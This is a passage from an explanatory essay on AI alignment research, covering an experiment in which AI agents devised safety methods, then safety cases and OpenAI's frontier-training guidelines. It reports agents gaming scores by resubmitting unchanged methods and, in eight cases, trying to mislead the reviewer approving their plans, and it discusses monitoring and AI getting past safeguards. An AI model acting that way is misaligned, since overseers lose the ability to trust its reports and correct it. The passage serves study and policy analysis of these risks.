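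For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. These are encouraging signs that the agents changed the models' behaviour and not just their scores. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

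The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues treat it as such. Only the agents could see how their ideas scored and improve them. The AI result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the expected best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for 150 methods and about one for four.

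In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which people need to align an AI more capable than the ones they have. But the difference in ability was small, and Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on this same audit.

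The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods reported in the study came from the cheating attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

They also warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures may appear only when an AI works for days. Most importantly for a first critical try, there is no benchmark for a failure nobody has seen, so the agents would have no score to improve.

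### Safety cases

Before developers train or release a more powerful AI, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. One approach is to require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing an AI as well as deploying it.

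Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that such a case could use in 2024. They differ in how much developers can test beforehand:

| Argument | Main claim | What developers can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried | Whether it can do dangerous tasks when people push it to succeed |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the AI if it tried | Whether people or other AIs can defeat the safeguards |
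| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | How it behaves when it has less power |
| Deference | Reliable AI advisers judge the AI safe | How well the advisers do on questions people can check |

The problem of the first critical try mostly affects safety arguments based on trustworthiness and deference. Developers can test whether an AI is unable to do harm without knowing its goals, but this argument fails once the AI is capable enough to do harm. Arguments based on control hold for longer, though a more capable AI may get past safeguards that stopped its predecessors.

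On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run that trains frontier models, the most advanced ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a longer-term goal. The company acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

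OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely require evidence about how developers train the model, contain it and monitor it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that someone from another team must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and that any senior reviewer can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a serious safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

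A dissenting report should help to expose weak assumptions, which is useful even when nobody can test the conclusion. But the senior reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. Boeing's employees were in a similar position when they certified parts of the company's aircraft. Outside auditors would make the process more credible if they had access and could also stop a training run.

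OpenAI has also tried to gather evidence in smaller steps. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company delayed its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, the company relies more on containment and monitoring, which are forms of control in the table's terms, until it has better evidence of trustworthiness.

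That evidence may become harder to obtain. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a post that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that, in the same post, the company proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

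Such thresholds would keep each step small, which would give Christiano's approach its best chance of working. OpenAI suggests defining them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and by other evaluations. But a small improvement in predicting text could still make an AI able to resist correction, and evaluators could not tell this from the perplexity score alone.
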